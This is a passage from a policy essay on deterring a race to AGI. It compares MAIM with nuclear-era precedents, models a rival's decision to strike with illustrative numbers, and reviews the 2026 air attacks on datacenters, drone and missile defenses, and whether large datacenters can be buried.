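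David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, also of RAND, take a related approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work. Many people expect the first state to achieve AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race driven by this expectation would be dangerous for the United States, whoever was ahead.

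The name of Frelinger and Mueller's strategy recalls a term from nuclear planning, in which a force that can "ride out" an attack can absorb it and still respond. They would make the American AI ecosystem more resilient, which should deter attacks and keep technical progress going if one came anyway. They would also develop counters to the new military capabilities that AI might give an adversary. The strategy's priority is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course that takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterward, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

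The second part of that plan has no close equivalent in MAIM, which assumes that a state cannot tolerate a rival's superintelligence and must therefore prevent it. If a state could develop adequate countermeasures, it would have less to fear from losing the race and less reason to attack the winner. However, American countermeasures would not reassure China about an American lead unless China had similar ones.

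Mueller makes the case for protection more fully in his chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He describes three strategies for averting a preventive attack: protecting the target, threatening retaliation and reassuring the potential attacker. These can conflict, since a state cannot get the most out of protection while leaving itself vulnerable in order to reassure others. But Mueller thinks many protective measures are a good tradeoff because they give their owner little offensive power compared with the tools of conventional war. A spare transformer or a second fiber-optic line, for example, does not threaten other states.

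That argument is persuasive if the rival mainly fears tanks and missiles, but less so if it fears what the datacenter will produce, since protecting a feared project makes it more likely to succeed. Mueller also sees practical drawbacks. The owner pays for most protection in advance, and an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. Low-risk attacks are a particular problem, because an attacker may try them even with a very small chance of success.

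### Why a datacenter fits neither precedent

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union threatened Chicago to influence decisions in Washington. It had no independent reason to destroy the city, because doing so would not have removed any American missiles. A rival that fears an AI project does have an independent reason to destroy its datacenter, because doing so would remove or at least delay the danger as well as hurt the owner.

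Under MAIM, each state would keep the ability to destroy whichever of its rival's assets it fears most. In Schelling's terms, this is much closer to a counterforce capability, which he thought tempted its owner to strike first, than to a countervalue one.

Fortifying a datacenter also doesn't intercept missiles, whereas city defenses were so alarming because they could stop a weakened retaliatory strike. If the United States attacked Russia with nuclear weapons, Russian retaliation would do the same damage to American cities whether American chips were above ground or under a mountain.

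The comparison with a missile silo has its own problem, because a country does not need its datacenters to retaliate. The United States could still retaliate with its submarines if it lost every AI datacenter. Mazarr wants to preserve an ability to retaliate "across a wide range of tools", but most of those tools are not in datacenters. Hardening the datacenters would therefore help his strategy mainly through denial, by persuading an attacker that the attack would fail.

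This separation between the datacenter and the means of retaliation helps MAIM. As the commenter on Wildeford's article notes, sabotaging a rival's AI project does not generally stop the rival from sabotaging yours. A state that destroys its rival's largest datacenter should therefore expect to lose its own, whereas a country that strikes first at silos full of ten-warhead missiles could end up far ahead.

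The benefit is smaller when one side has much less to lose, as China currently does. Mueller suggests that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own datacenters to destroy its opponent's more valuable ones. The missile comparison also fits better as governments come to depend on AI for defense. If a datacenter runs the systems that detect cyberattacks or help direct missile defenses, losing it could weaken the owner's ability to defend itself, and perhaps to retaliate. Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it may look more escalatory than the attacker intended.

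A datacenter can therefore be valuable property that a rival can threaten to destroy, the source of a power that the rival fears, and part of the owner's defenses. The closest Cold War match may be a silo-based missile with ten accurate warheads, which its owner could use to retaliate or to disarm an opponent. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the missile was a finished weapon with fairly well-known abilities, while the superintelligence that rivals fear does not yet exist.

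In that respect a datacenter is more like a uranium enrichment plant. Enrichment has civilian uses, and outsiders may disagree about whether the owner is working toward a bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja's own comparison with Iran's nuclear program fits well here, and Mueller notes that nearly all the ways to attack an AI project are familiar from past efforts to stop nuclear ones. Those efforts are good evidence that states will sabotage a project they fear, but weaker evidence for mutual restraint, because Iran could not sabotage the American nuclear arsenal in return.

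### Can MAIM's defenders still use the precedent?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible attacks, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the means of retaliation would survive, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether states could keep control of the technology. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies a more general test, in which deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat of consequences for anyone who crosses it. It also finds that MAIM in its current form does not meet this test.

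Hendrycks and Khoja object to this kind of scoring. They call the parallel with mutual assured destruction "pedagogical" and say their argument depends on features specific to AI. For example, MAIM does not need a secure second strike because it does not rely on retaliation. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

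Much of this is fair, but it weakens the comparison with missile defense. McNamara's case against defending cities was entirely about retaliation. If MAIM does not depend on retaliation, his conclusion does not apply to datacenters just because both cases involve protecting something.

Hendrycks and Khoja can still argue, more modestly, that a state will alarm its rivals if it removes their means of restraining it. This is plausible, but they need evidence about AI to support it. The history of missile defense would not settle the matter even if the cases were more similar, because the Soviet Union was building a missile defense around Moscow while McNamara was arguing against defending cities.

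Mueller attributes mutual vulnerability in the nuclear age far more to the physics that made missile defense difficult than to any American desire to be vulnerable. That history therefore doesn't show that states readily choose vulnerability. If burying or dispersing datacenters turned out to be easy, governments might be much less willing to refrain from it.

The precedent would apply directly if AI could produce a working missile defense or find and destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja include advanced anti-missile technology among the "superweapons" that superintelligence might create. If it could, fortifying a datacenter would protect the development of a missile defense, and McNamara's reasoning about first strikes would apply.

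James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks this is very unlikely. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would need an enormously complex plan to work the first time, without having tested it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect vital systems from outside networks. Fearon expects AGI to leave mutual nuclear vulnerability in place, which would limit how much any state could coerce another. But he allows that AGI might improve missile defense or targeting enough to cause more nuclear arms racing. Mueller adds that a government may attack because it believes a rival is close to such a breakthrough, even if the breakthrough is a fantasy.

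### Two disputes about the facts

The analogies matter less than two questions of fact. The first is how sudden and decisive an AI lead would be. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge "from a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive at different times in different fields. New scientific ideas would still need testing and new products would still need factories, so many advantages would take years to become useful. If so, no state would gain permanent dominance at a single moment, and rivals would have little reason to bomb datacenters to prevent it.

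Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to be much more abrupt. They report that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they think is long enough for rivals to intervene. David Abecassis, one of their critics, argues that the process might take only days or weeks.

MAIM depends on AI progress being neither too fast nor too slow. Delaney points out that rivals may miss a very fast takeoff, while a very slow one may never give anyone a decisive lead. Rivals must also recognize the danger, and Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr finds that most reports on official Chinese views describe a gradual competition, with no approaching moment of strategic defeat. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might even be content to let the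 United States get to AGI first if they thought they could copy the technology and put it to better use.

The other dispute is over whether threats to strike are credible. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American datacenter would presumably be even more provocative. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

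Less destructive acts are easier to threaten and to carry out. Mueller is sure that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to bring a nuclear response, though nobody can say in advance which ones. But an attack small enough to deny may also be too small to stop a large project. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that escalating in steps would address this, with each act of sabotage making the next threat more believable.

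Delaney gives a rough probability for each step of the argument. He sees a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If it does, he sees a 60% chance that China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he sees a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, but they help locate disagreements. Someone who accepts Mazarr's view of gradual progress would lower the first, and someone who shares the RAND group's doubts about credibility would lower the second.

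Delaney also shows why it is hard to tell what hardening is for. He lists it as a sensible policy for people who want the United States to race ahead despite threats of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney's joint article describes a similar option that combines hardening with secrecy and a promise of massive retaliation, and keeps open the possibility of "decisive US victory". Mazarr wants hardening because he hopes to avoid a confrontation, but the construction could look much the same in either case.

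### A simple model of the decision to strike

A small model can show how these beliefs affect a rival's choice. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it considers one government that is watching another country's AI project. The model uses four quantities:

- q is the probability that the project will prove threatening.
- L is the loss that the rival would avert by stopping a threatening project.
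- p is the probability that an attack would succeed.
- C is the cost of the attack to the rival, including any retaliation. (In the earlier calculation about the project's owner, C was the cost of the project.)

If the rival has confirmed that the project is threatening, an attack pays when

pL > C

If it only suspects this, the attack averts a loss only in the cases where the suspicion is correct. Compared with never striking, an attack on suspicion pays when

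qpL > C

Suppose that p is 0.8, L is 100, C is 30 and q is 0.5. Striking now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 30, or 10, which is better than never striking. But the rival can also wait for confirmation. Half the time the project will turn out to be harmless and the rival won't strike, so it gains and loses nothing. The other half of the time it will strike a confirmed threat and gain 0.8 × 100 − 30, or 50. Waiting is worth 25 on average, so the rival waits.

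The difference of 15 is the average loss from attacking a project that would have proved harmless. The rival can avoid that loss by waiting, provided that confirmation comes in time and a later attack is as likely to work and no more expensive. Striking early makes sense only if the rival doubts one of those conditions.

The table changes one assumption at a time and compares the results with never striking.

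| Assumption | Value of striking now | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 25 | Wait for confirmation |
| Only a 20% chance that confirmation of a real threat comes in time | 10 | 5 | Strike now |
| An attack costs 90 because retaliation is likely | −50 | 0 | Never strike |
| The averted loss is only 30 because a lead would be modest | −18 | 0 | Never strike |

The second row describes the sudden breakthrough that Abecassis worries about. With these numbers, the rival strikes early if the chance of timely confirmation is below 40%. This is a problem for MAIM because the abrupt progress that makes an AI lead so frightening also makes waiting riskier. It is also why Hendrycks and Khoja care so much about transparency, which would make a timely warning more likely.

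The last two rows are closer to the RAND group's view of the world. When the rival would lose a lot by attacking or the threat is modest, it does not strike even after confirmation, so hardening takes away leverage the rival would never have used. The owner therefore needs protection against that rival less. Mazarr can still defend the expense, because governments may come to believe a sudden breakthrough is near. Protection would also help against smaller attackers and cheap sabotage.

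Real decisions would involve far more than this simple model includes. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash) develops a broader framework of the variables that could tempt a state to go to war over AGI. The project's owner makes no choices in the simple model, whereas *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race as a series of formal games between players. The model also holds p and C fixed, although a rival may expect p to fall as protection is built, and building away from cities may lower C.

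Even so, it shows why the two camps can disagree about the same finished bunker. Suppose protection has cut the chance of a successful attack from 80% to 20%. Attacking a confirmed threat would now avert a loss of 20 on average but bring the rival a loss of 30, so the rival would not strike. Mazarr would count this as success. But the project still has a 50% chance of proving threatening, and the rival's expected loss has risen from 25 to 50 because it no longer has a worthwhile way to stop the project. Frelinger and Mueller would have the rival develop countermeasures to reduce the loss a threatening project would cause. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any countermeasure would be adequate against a state that alone had superintelligence.

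## What have attacks on datacenters shown about defending them from the air?

Until 2026, there was almost no combat evidence of how easily an attacker could disable a datacenter. In early March that year, Iran hit three Amazon sites in the Gulf, which *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes as probably the first deliberate air attack on datacenters in any conflict. By the end of October, Russia and Ukraine had also bombed each other's datacenters.

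Attacks probably succeed less often than these cases suggest, because attacks that air defenses stop seldom make the news. The cases are much better evidence of what happens to a datacenter and its users once a weapon gets through.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Two of the Amazon sites were in the United Arab Emirates and one was in Bahrain. The strikes interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, reported structural damage, power disruptions, and water damage from firefighting.

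The sites provided ordinary cloud services, and no public evidence suggests they trained frontier models. They may still have had a military role. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Kahn notes that nobody has publicly established whether the strikes affected military computing.

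AWS divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", groups of datacenters that are separate enough for one to keep running if another has a fire or a power failure. On September 15, about six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones or data held only in Bahrain. The damage in Bahrain extended across several zones and exceeded what AWS designs its multi-zone services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

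Customers with copies farther away did much better. Most had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach, according to the AWS statement quoted in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). AWS was still replacing equipment in September and promised only an update "in the coming months".

Availability zones failed in Bahrain because they are designed to protect against accidents, which seldom happen in several places at once. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of a disaster in a given year (an invented figure) and the causes were unrelated, the chance of losing all three in the same year would be one in a million. In a deliberate attack the risks are related, because an enemy with a reason to hit one zone usually has the same reason to hit the others.

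About a month after Amazon was hit, another attack damaged an Oracle datacenter in Dubai, as Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College recount in an article for the Modern War Institute. Iran then declared eighteen large technology companies military targets. In October its security chief warned that datacenters would be targets again if the fighting resumed. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that AWS, Microsoft, Oracle or Google can reasonably assure their Gulf customers that such disruptions will not recur.

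### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

Russia attacked Ukrainian datacenters shortly before Ukraine attacked Russian ones. The Russian strikes disrupted internet service and television broadcasts, according to the Associated Press story *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (Fortune, 2026). Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the damage. Russian companies could not prepare in the same way because Russia requires them to keep their data in the country.

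Ukraine's retaliation lasted much of October. The table gives the main strikes.

| Date | Site | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Cloud services and AI; housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Cloud services; either this site or Vladimir housed the third supercomputer |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Cloud services; see Kaluga |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | AI hub under construction; due to host Russia's biggest supercomputer in 2027 |
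| October 18 | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | Social media |

Ukrainian forces also hit a datacenter belonging to the Russian finance ministry, as DCD's *Russian finance ministry data center struck by Ukrainian forces* reports.

The strikes disrupted banking, ride-hailing, Yandex's voice assistant and several AI chatbots, and arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings. The Yandex and Sberbank sites accounted for about 11% of Russia's datacenter capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex had held drills for an accident that disabled one of its six datacenters, but Ukraine hit three in four days.

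By November 10, Yandex had restored access to 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. The other 2.84% is permanently lost because the strikes destroyed the equipment and the customers had no backups on the platform. The lost data could amount to 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that the company has since made backups the default and opened new zones at secret locations.

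An AI developer could protect its models in the same way. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about two terabytes if each parameter occupies two bytes. Developers can easily keep copies of a file that size on several continents, and they save their progress regularly during training. A strike on a datacenter is therefore unlikely to destroy a model, but the owner would have to replace the lost computing power or find it elsewhere.

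Yandex's three supercomputers seem to have survived the strikes. On October 26, Yandex said that all three were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, where it was still setting them up. Soon after the strikes, the Council on Foreign Relations had expected a setback to Russian AI because the machines use Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace. A source cited in Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) said the machines do not depend on one another, so Yandex can put them in different places.

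This is the company's own account. Moving a supercomputer also interrupts its work, even if every chip survives, and a frontier cluster would be much harder to move. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*, the whole Kaluga site is rated at 63 megawatts. That is about 6% of the IT power at Amazon's New Carlisle. Still, the episode shows that an attack can stop a datacenter without destroying its most valuable contents.

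Experts cited by the Russian newspaper Kommersant expected Yandex to need about six months to replace its damaged equipment. Delaney's standard for effective sabotage is a six-month delay to American AI development, but a six-month repair does not delay a country's AI program that long if the work can continue elsewhere.

The Balakovo strike is harder to interpret because Sberbank's site there was unfinished and had few customers to disrupt. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main rival in AI, said that all its services were operating normally, but this is weak evidence about its air defenses. Some commentators nevertheless took the statement as proof that Sberbank protects its datacenters better than Yandex does, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story.

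### Defending a site that cannot move

Area defense uses long-range radars and missiles to protect a whole region, including any cities, bases and datacenters in it. Point defense protects a single site from within a few miles, using guns, short-range missiles, small interceptor drones or jammers that cut a drone off from its operator or its navigation signals.

A datacenter's fixed position makes both kinds of defense easier to plan but also gives the attacker time to prepare. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts datacenters, which a government can't move when it fears an attack, with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October.

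Russia had air defenses near the Yandex sites, and it is unclear why they failed. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that Russia does not have enough air defense to cover such a big country. Area defense has this problem in any large country. Point defense needs less equipment at each site, but a government has to choose which sites to protect.

Even a good point defense can fail if the attacker sends enough weapons at once, which is called saturation. For example, a site might have 60 interceptors, each with a 90% chance of stopping a drone. If 30 drones arrive and the defenders fire once at each, three get through on average. If they fire twice at each, each drone has a 1% chance of getting through, but there is still a 26% chance that at least one does. If 100 drones arrive together, the defenders can fire at only 60 of them, and about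 46 get through.

These calculations assume that each shot is independent. In practice, a single fault, such as a broken radar or a tired crew, can let a whole raid through. One drone might do little harm to a datacenter with plenty of spare power and cooling, but it could shut down one that lacks them.

The usual objection to shooting down drones is the cost. An interceptor missile for the American Patriot system costs roughly $4 million, about a hundred times as much as one of Iran's Shahed drones, which public estimates put at about $20,000 to $50,000. Patriots used against Shaheds therefore fail Nitze's test for missile defense, which was whether a country could add defenses more cheaply than its opponent could add weapons to overcome them.

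Comparing the two prices ignores what the interceptor protects. A one-gigawatt datacenter typically costs $44 billion, so a $4 million interceptor pays for itself if it prevents damage worth about one ten-thousandth of that. The more serious problem is that defenders run out of interceptors. The American war with Iran drained the stockpile of Patriots, leaving Ukraine short of them, and Russia took advantage by stepping up its attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure. A datacenter owner with billions of dollars may still be unable to buy interceptors, because governments at war want them too.

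Ukraine has fielded a cheaper defense, small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If one costs $5,000 and succeeds half the time, the defender needs two on average, or $10,000 worth, to stop each attacking drone. This would pass Nitze's test against a Shahed. The defender would also have to pay for radars and crews that stay on duty for years without seeing an attack, but that expense is modest compared with the price of the largest datacenters.

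### Can anything stop a hypersonic missile?

Part of the case for MAIM in 2025 was that nobody can defend an above-ground datacenter against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. If so, a major power could destroy its rival's largest sites however much the rival spent on interceptors.

Air defenses can stop some very fast missiles, but attackers can adapt to make this harder. In May 2023, a Ukrainian crew near Kyiv used a Patriot to shoot down a Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile that Russia describes as hypersonic. Ukraine later reported less success against Russian ballistic missiles after Russia made them maneuver more as they approached their targets.

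Long-range ballistic missiles have traveled at hypersonic speeds since the 1950s. Newer glide vehicles, such as the one on China's DF-17 missile, also maneuver for much of their flight, which makes it hard to predict where an interceptor should meet them. No defender has had to stop a DF-17 in combat, so the closest available comparison is the Kinzhal, which is only loosely similar.

Faster weapons give defenders less time to react. A drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour takes nearly 17 minutes to cover 50 kilometers, while a missile at five times the speed of sound takes about half a minute. A crew has time to identify the drone, fire at it, and fire again if it misses. It may get only one or two shots at the missile, and the guns and jammers that work against drones are of little use against missiles this fast.

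The case that datacenters remain vulnerable does not depend on hypersonic weapons, because a major power could also overwhelm a site's defenses with ordinary ballistic or cruise missiles. A more defensible claim is that a site with the best interceptors might survive a few fast missiles but not a large, sustained attack.

China might not be willing to fire missiles at New Carlisle. Most of its conventional missiles cannot reach the American interior, and a long-range missile that could would look much like a nuclear one to American warning systems. Vogt and Kollars think large countries such as the United States and China get some protection "from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks" by building within their own borders. New Carlisle's main defenses against Chinese missiles are probably its distance from China and the fear of nuclear war.

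### Who pays for the defenses and who operates them

Datacenter companies mostly protect their buildings from people on the ground. Kahn points out that fences, access controls and cameras help against spies and intruders but not against an air attack. Companies can't fix this just by buying equipment. American law, for example, treats a drone as an aircraft and generally leaves shooting it down or jamming it to government agencies. The owner of an American datacenter could buy radar and warning systems but would depend on the government for much of the defense.

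Russia is still working out how to divide responsibility for protecting datacenters from the air. Its digital ministry is in talks with the military about protecting them, and a decree President Vladimir Putin issued in August lets the state take over the administration of poorly protected facilities. The ministry has also approved guidance on drone protection that includes putting strategically important sites underground, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). Companies and their customers would bear at least some of the cost. EconoTimes' *Russia Circulates Data Center Defense Guidance After Drone Strikes* (2026), citing Kommersant, reports that industry sources expect protection to raise the price of datacenter services by about 10%.

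The revised plans for the Abu Dhabi campus may also include air defenses. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council under President Biden, said after the March strikes that building more in the Middle East might mean "missile defense on data centers".

Some Americans had made similar proposals for domestic sites before any of the attacks. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*, published in November 2025, called on Washington to designate the most important groups of datacenters as "National Compute Nodes". These would receive physical defenses comparable to those of strategic ports and air bases, and priority access to transformers, fiber routes and electricity. It also called for datacenters in more regions, so that no single attack or grid failure could paralyze national decision-making.

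While interceptors are scarce, any government that adopts such a plan will have to choose between protecting datacenters and protecting power stations or cities, unless they are close enough for one battery to cover both. Voters may accept less protection elsewhere for the sake of a datacenter that runs banking or military systems, but they may be less willing to do so for one that trains a private company's next model.

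### What air defense does to stability

None of the attacks in 2026 was an attempt to stop a frontier AI project. The closest were Ukraine's October strikes, which Reuters described as appearing to target Russia's ambition to match American and Chinese AI. Ukraine said it was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data sites, and the two countries had already attacked each other's refineries and power stations. Russian AI also trails the leaders, by up to nine months according to Sberbank or by three to five years according to a Kremlin-aligned university cited by the Council on Foreign Relations.

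The attackers were also already at war, so striking datacenters added little to the risks they faced. A peacetime strike by China or the United States on the other's homeland would start a war between nuclear powers. The 2026 attacks therefore provide considerable evidence about whether a weapon can disable a datacenter, but very little about whether either country would use one for that purpose.

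Air defense could make a large difference against a weaker attacker. Suppose a regional enemy would gain 20 from disabling a datacenter and lose 5 by attacking. If its drones have an 80% chance of success, its expected net gain is 0.8 × 20 − 5, or 11. If guns and interceptor drones cut that chance to 20%, the enemy can expect to lose 1 and has no reason to attack. The owner also avoids the danger of blaming its main rival when someone else's drones hit a datacenter during a crisis.

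This seems to leave mutual vulnerability between major powers intact, because guns against small drones will not stop a large missile attack. But a major power can use drones too, and might prefer them because they're cheaper and easier to deny. Suppose a rival has confirmed that an AI project is threatening and would avert a loss of 100 by stopping it. The table compares a deniable drone attack with a missile strike, again with invented numbers.

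| | Chance of success | Cost to the rival | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones, undefended site | 70% | 10 | 60 |
| Drones, site with drone defenses | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| Missiles, retaliation unlikely | 80% | 30 | 50 |
| Missiles, retaliation likely | 80% | 90 | −10 |

If the datacenter has no defenses, the rival chooses drones. If the owner installs drone defenses and retaliation for a missile strike is unlikely, the rival switches to missiles. It loses little leverage, but a missile strike is much more likely than a drone attack to start a war. *Against racing to AGI* raises a similar concern about cybersecurity.

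If retaliation is likely, a missile strike isn't worth it for the rival, which is left with drone attacks that usually fail. Drone defenses then remove most of the rival's leverage, even if they can't stop a single missile. How vulnerable datacenters remain once they have drone defenses therefore depends on whether the threat of a missile strike is credible. The RAND group doubts that it is, so on its view even fairly cheap defenses could weaken MAIM considerably.

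The drone attack on a defended site also illustrates Mueller's warning about low-risk attacks. If success is worth 100 to the rival and the rival expects to lose 10 by attacking, a 20% chance of success still gives it an average net gain of 10. To deter the attack, the owner would have to reduce the chance of success below 10% or increase the rival's expected loss, for example by getting better at identifying who was responsible.

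A long-range missile defense system beside a datacenter near a large city also defends the city, so McNamara's argument against heavy missile defenses applies to it much better than to a bunker. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a national missile defense, later named Golden Dome, meant to protect against Russian and Chinese missiles as well as those of weaker countries. If it worked well, it would defend American datacenters without special arrangements for them, but Moscow and Beijing would worry much more about their nuclear deterrents.

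A short-range system around an isolated datacenter would be far less alarming, since it couldn't protect a city or a distant missile field. It would also be much easier to remove than a bunker. Many air defense units are mobile, so a government could offer to withdraw them during negotiations, but it could also redeploy them within days. If the batteries arrived suddenly during a crisis, a rival might conclude that the owner expected an attack or was about to do something that would provoke one.

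## Can the largest AI datacenters be buried?

A government that cannot count on shooting down every missile could try to protect its chips by burying them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this would be impractical for the largest datacenters. They write that building deep underground can take three to five times as long as building a standard datacenter, and that it draws money away from chips and pushes total spending into "the several hundreds of billions". They expect cooling to be much harder than at smaller underground sites. They also think it would be "prohibitively difficult" to fit in ten times as many chips if the project later needed them.

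The paper gives no source or calculation for any of this, although MAIM depends on it a good deal. Existing sites and simple physics support the paper's claims about heat and, in part, about expansion, but it probably overstates the cost of the bunker itself.

### How large are existing underground datacenters?

Lefdal, in a former mine on Norway's west coast, is one of the largest underground datacenters that owners have described publicly. It opened in 2017 and has 75 halls, a floor area of 120,000 square meters and room for up to 200 megawatts, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center*. Its operating capacity is only 37 megawatts, with another 43 under construction, according to 3i Infrastructure, an investment company that has agreed to pay about €300 million for a majority stake.

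| Site | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| Lefdal, operating | 37 |
| Lefdal, including current construction | 80 |
| Lefdal, stated maximum | 200 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 or 1,246 |

The figures for the four American sites are Epoch AI's estimates of IT power, and Lefdal's owners may define capacity differently. Epoch AI's two listings give different figures for Colossus 2, and the higher one would make it larger than New Carlisle. Whichever site is larger, New Carlisle has about 28 times Lefdal's operating capacity and five times its stated maximum.

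Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts Abilene's computing capacity in late October at the equivalent of 764,000 H100 chips on 618 megawatts, or about 1,240 per megawatt. With the same hardware, 80 megawatts at Lefdal would support the equivalent of about 99,000. That is almost exactly what Colossus 1 had when it set the world record in September 2024, so a buried site of this size would be about two years behind the frontier.

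Floor space probably isn't the limit on underground sites. Lefdal can support liquid-cooled racks that draw 300 kilowatts each, according to a report carried by BeBeez. At that density, a gigawatt of hardware would fit in about 3,300 racks, a plausible number to put inside a mountain.

An underground site can also expand if its owner plans for it. At Lefdal, the mine already contains empty halls, and the operator is preparing more. Expansion is harder for an owner who digs only enough space for the first set of chips, because it requires more drilling or blasting (Fadilpasic, 2026, *There's A Big Problem With Building Data Centers Underground*). The tenfold expansion that worries Hendrycks and colleagues is plausible, since the record for a single site will rise tenfold in just under two years if it keeps doubling every seven months. Some of that growth comes from better chips, though, which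 an owner can install in existing halls.

### Getting rid of a gigawatt of heat

A datacenter that draws one gigawatt gives off nearly one billion joules of heat every second, even if it is buried. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules. If evaporation did all the cooling, the site would need about 417 kilograms of water a second, or 36,000 tonnes a day, enough to fill about 14 Olympic swimming pools.

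Air requires much larger openings. The volume needed each second is

V = P / (ρ × c × ΔT)

where P is the heat in watts, ρ is the density of air (about 1.2 kilograms per cubic meter), c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of air by one degree (about 1,005 joules) and ΔT is how much the air warms up. For a gigawatt of heat and a rise of 15 °C, V is about 55,000 cubic meters a second. If the air moved at 10 meters a second, it would take 69 tunnels, each 10 meters wide and 8 meters high, to bring it in, and as many again to let it out.

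Engineers would use water to carry the heat out of the mountain instead. If the water warms by 10 °C, removing a gigawatt takes a flow of about 24 cubic meters a second. At 3 meters a second, that fits in a pipe a little over three meters wide, with a second pipe for the return flow. The pipes could be buried too, but they have to end somewhere that can absorb the heat. At most inland sites, this means cooling towers or large banks of fans on the surface.

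These numbers are too low for the largest sites. Epoch AI finds that a datacenter's total power is typically about 1.3 times its IT power, because cooling and other equipment also use electricity. At that ratio, New Carlisle would draw about 1.35 gigawatts, and cooling it by evaporation would use more than 48,000 tonnes of water a day.

Lefdal avoids cooling towers by using cold water from a fjord. The level described in the BeBeez report has twelve 7.5-megawatt heat exchangers, which provide 90 megawatts of cooling. A one-gigawatt site would need about 133 of them, but the sea can absorb the heat. A coastal nuclear reactor that generates one gigawatt of electricity typically releases about two gigawatts of heat into the sea. An underwater intake is also harder to find and hit than a field of cooling towers.

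The best place to bury a very large datacenter is therefore a mountain beside cold, deep water, with more than a gigawatt of electricity nearby. Few places have all three. Fadilpasic notes that even for ordinary datacenters, not many mines are close to a power source and already have the necessary connections.

One company, The Renaissance System, thinks it can avoid these restrictions. It is marketing an underground design that it says could support up to 1,000 megawatts of IT load on 30 acres without grid electricity or municipal water (Salivio 2026, *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design*). It hopes for its first deals in Virginia in 2027. A gigawatt on 30 acres would produce about 8 kilowatts of heat per square meter of land, roughly eight times the intensity of noon sunlight, and on-site generators would add more. Until a customer builds one, the design is weak evidence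 that a gigawatt datacenter can go underground in Virginia.

### What an attacker could still hit

Power lines are the most obvious remaining target. When Lefdal expanded its supply from 20 to 80 megawatts, it put the new transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain, partly to protect them from drones, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*. But the electricity still comes from the regional 132-kilovolt network outside.

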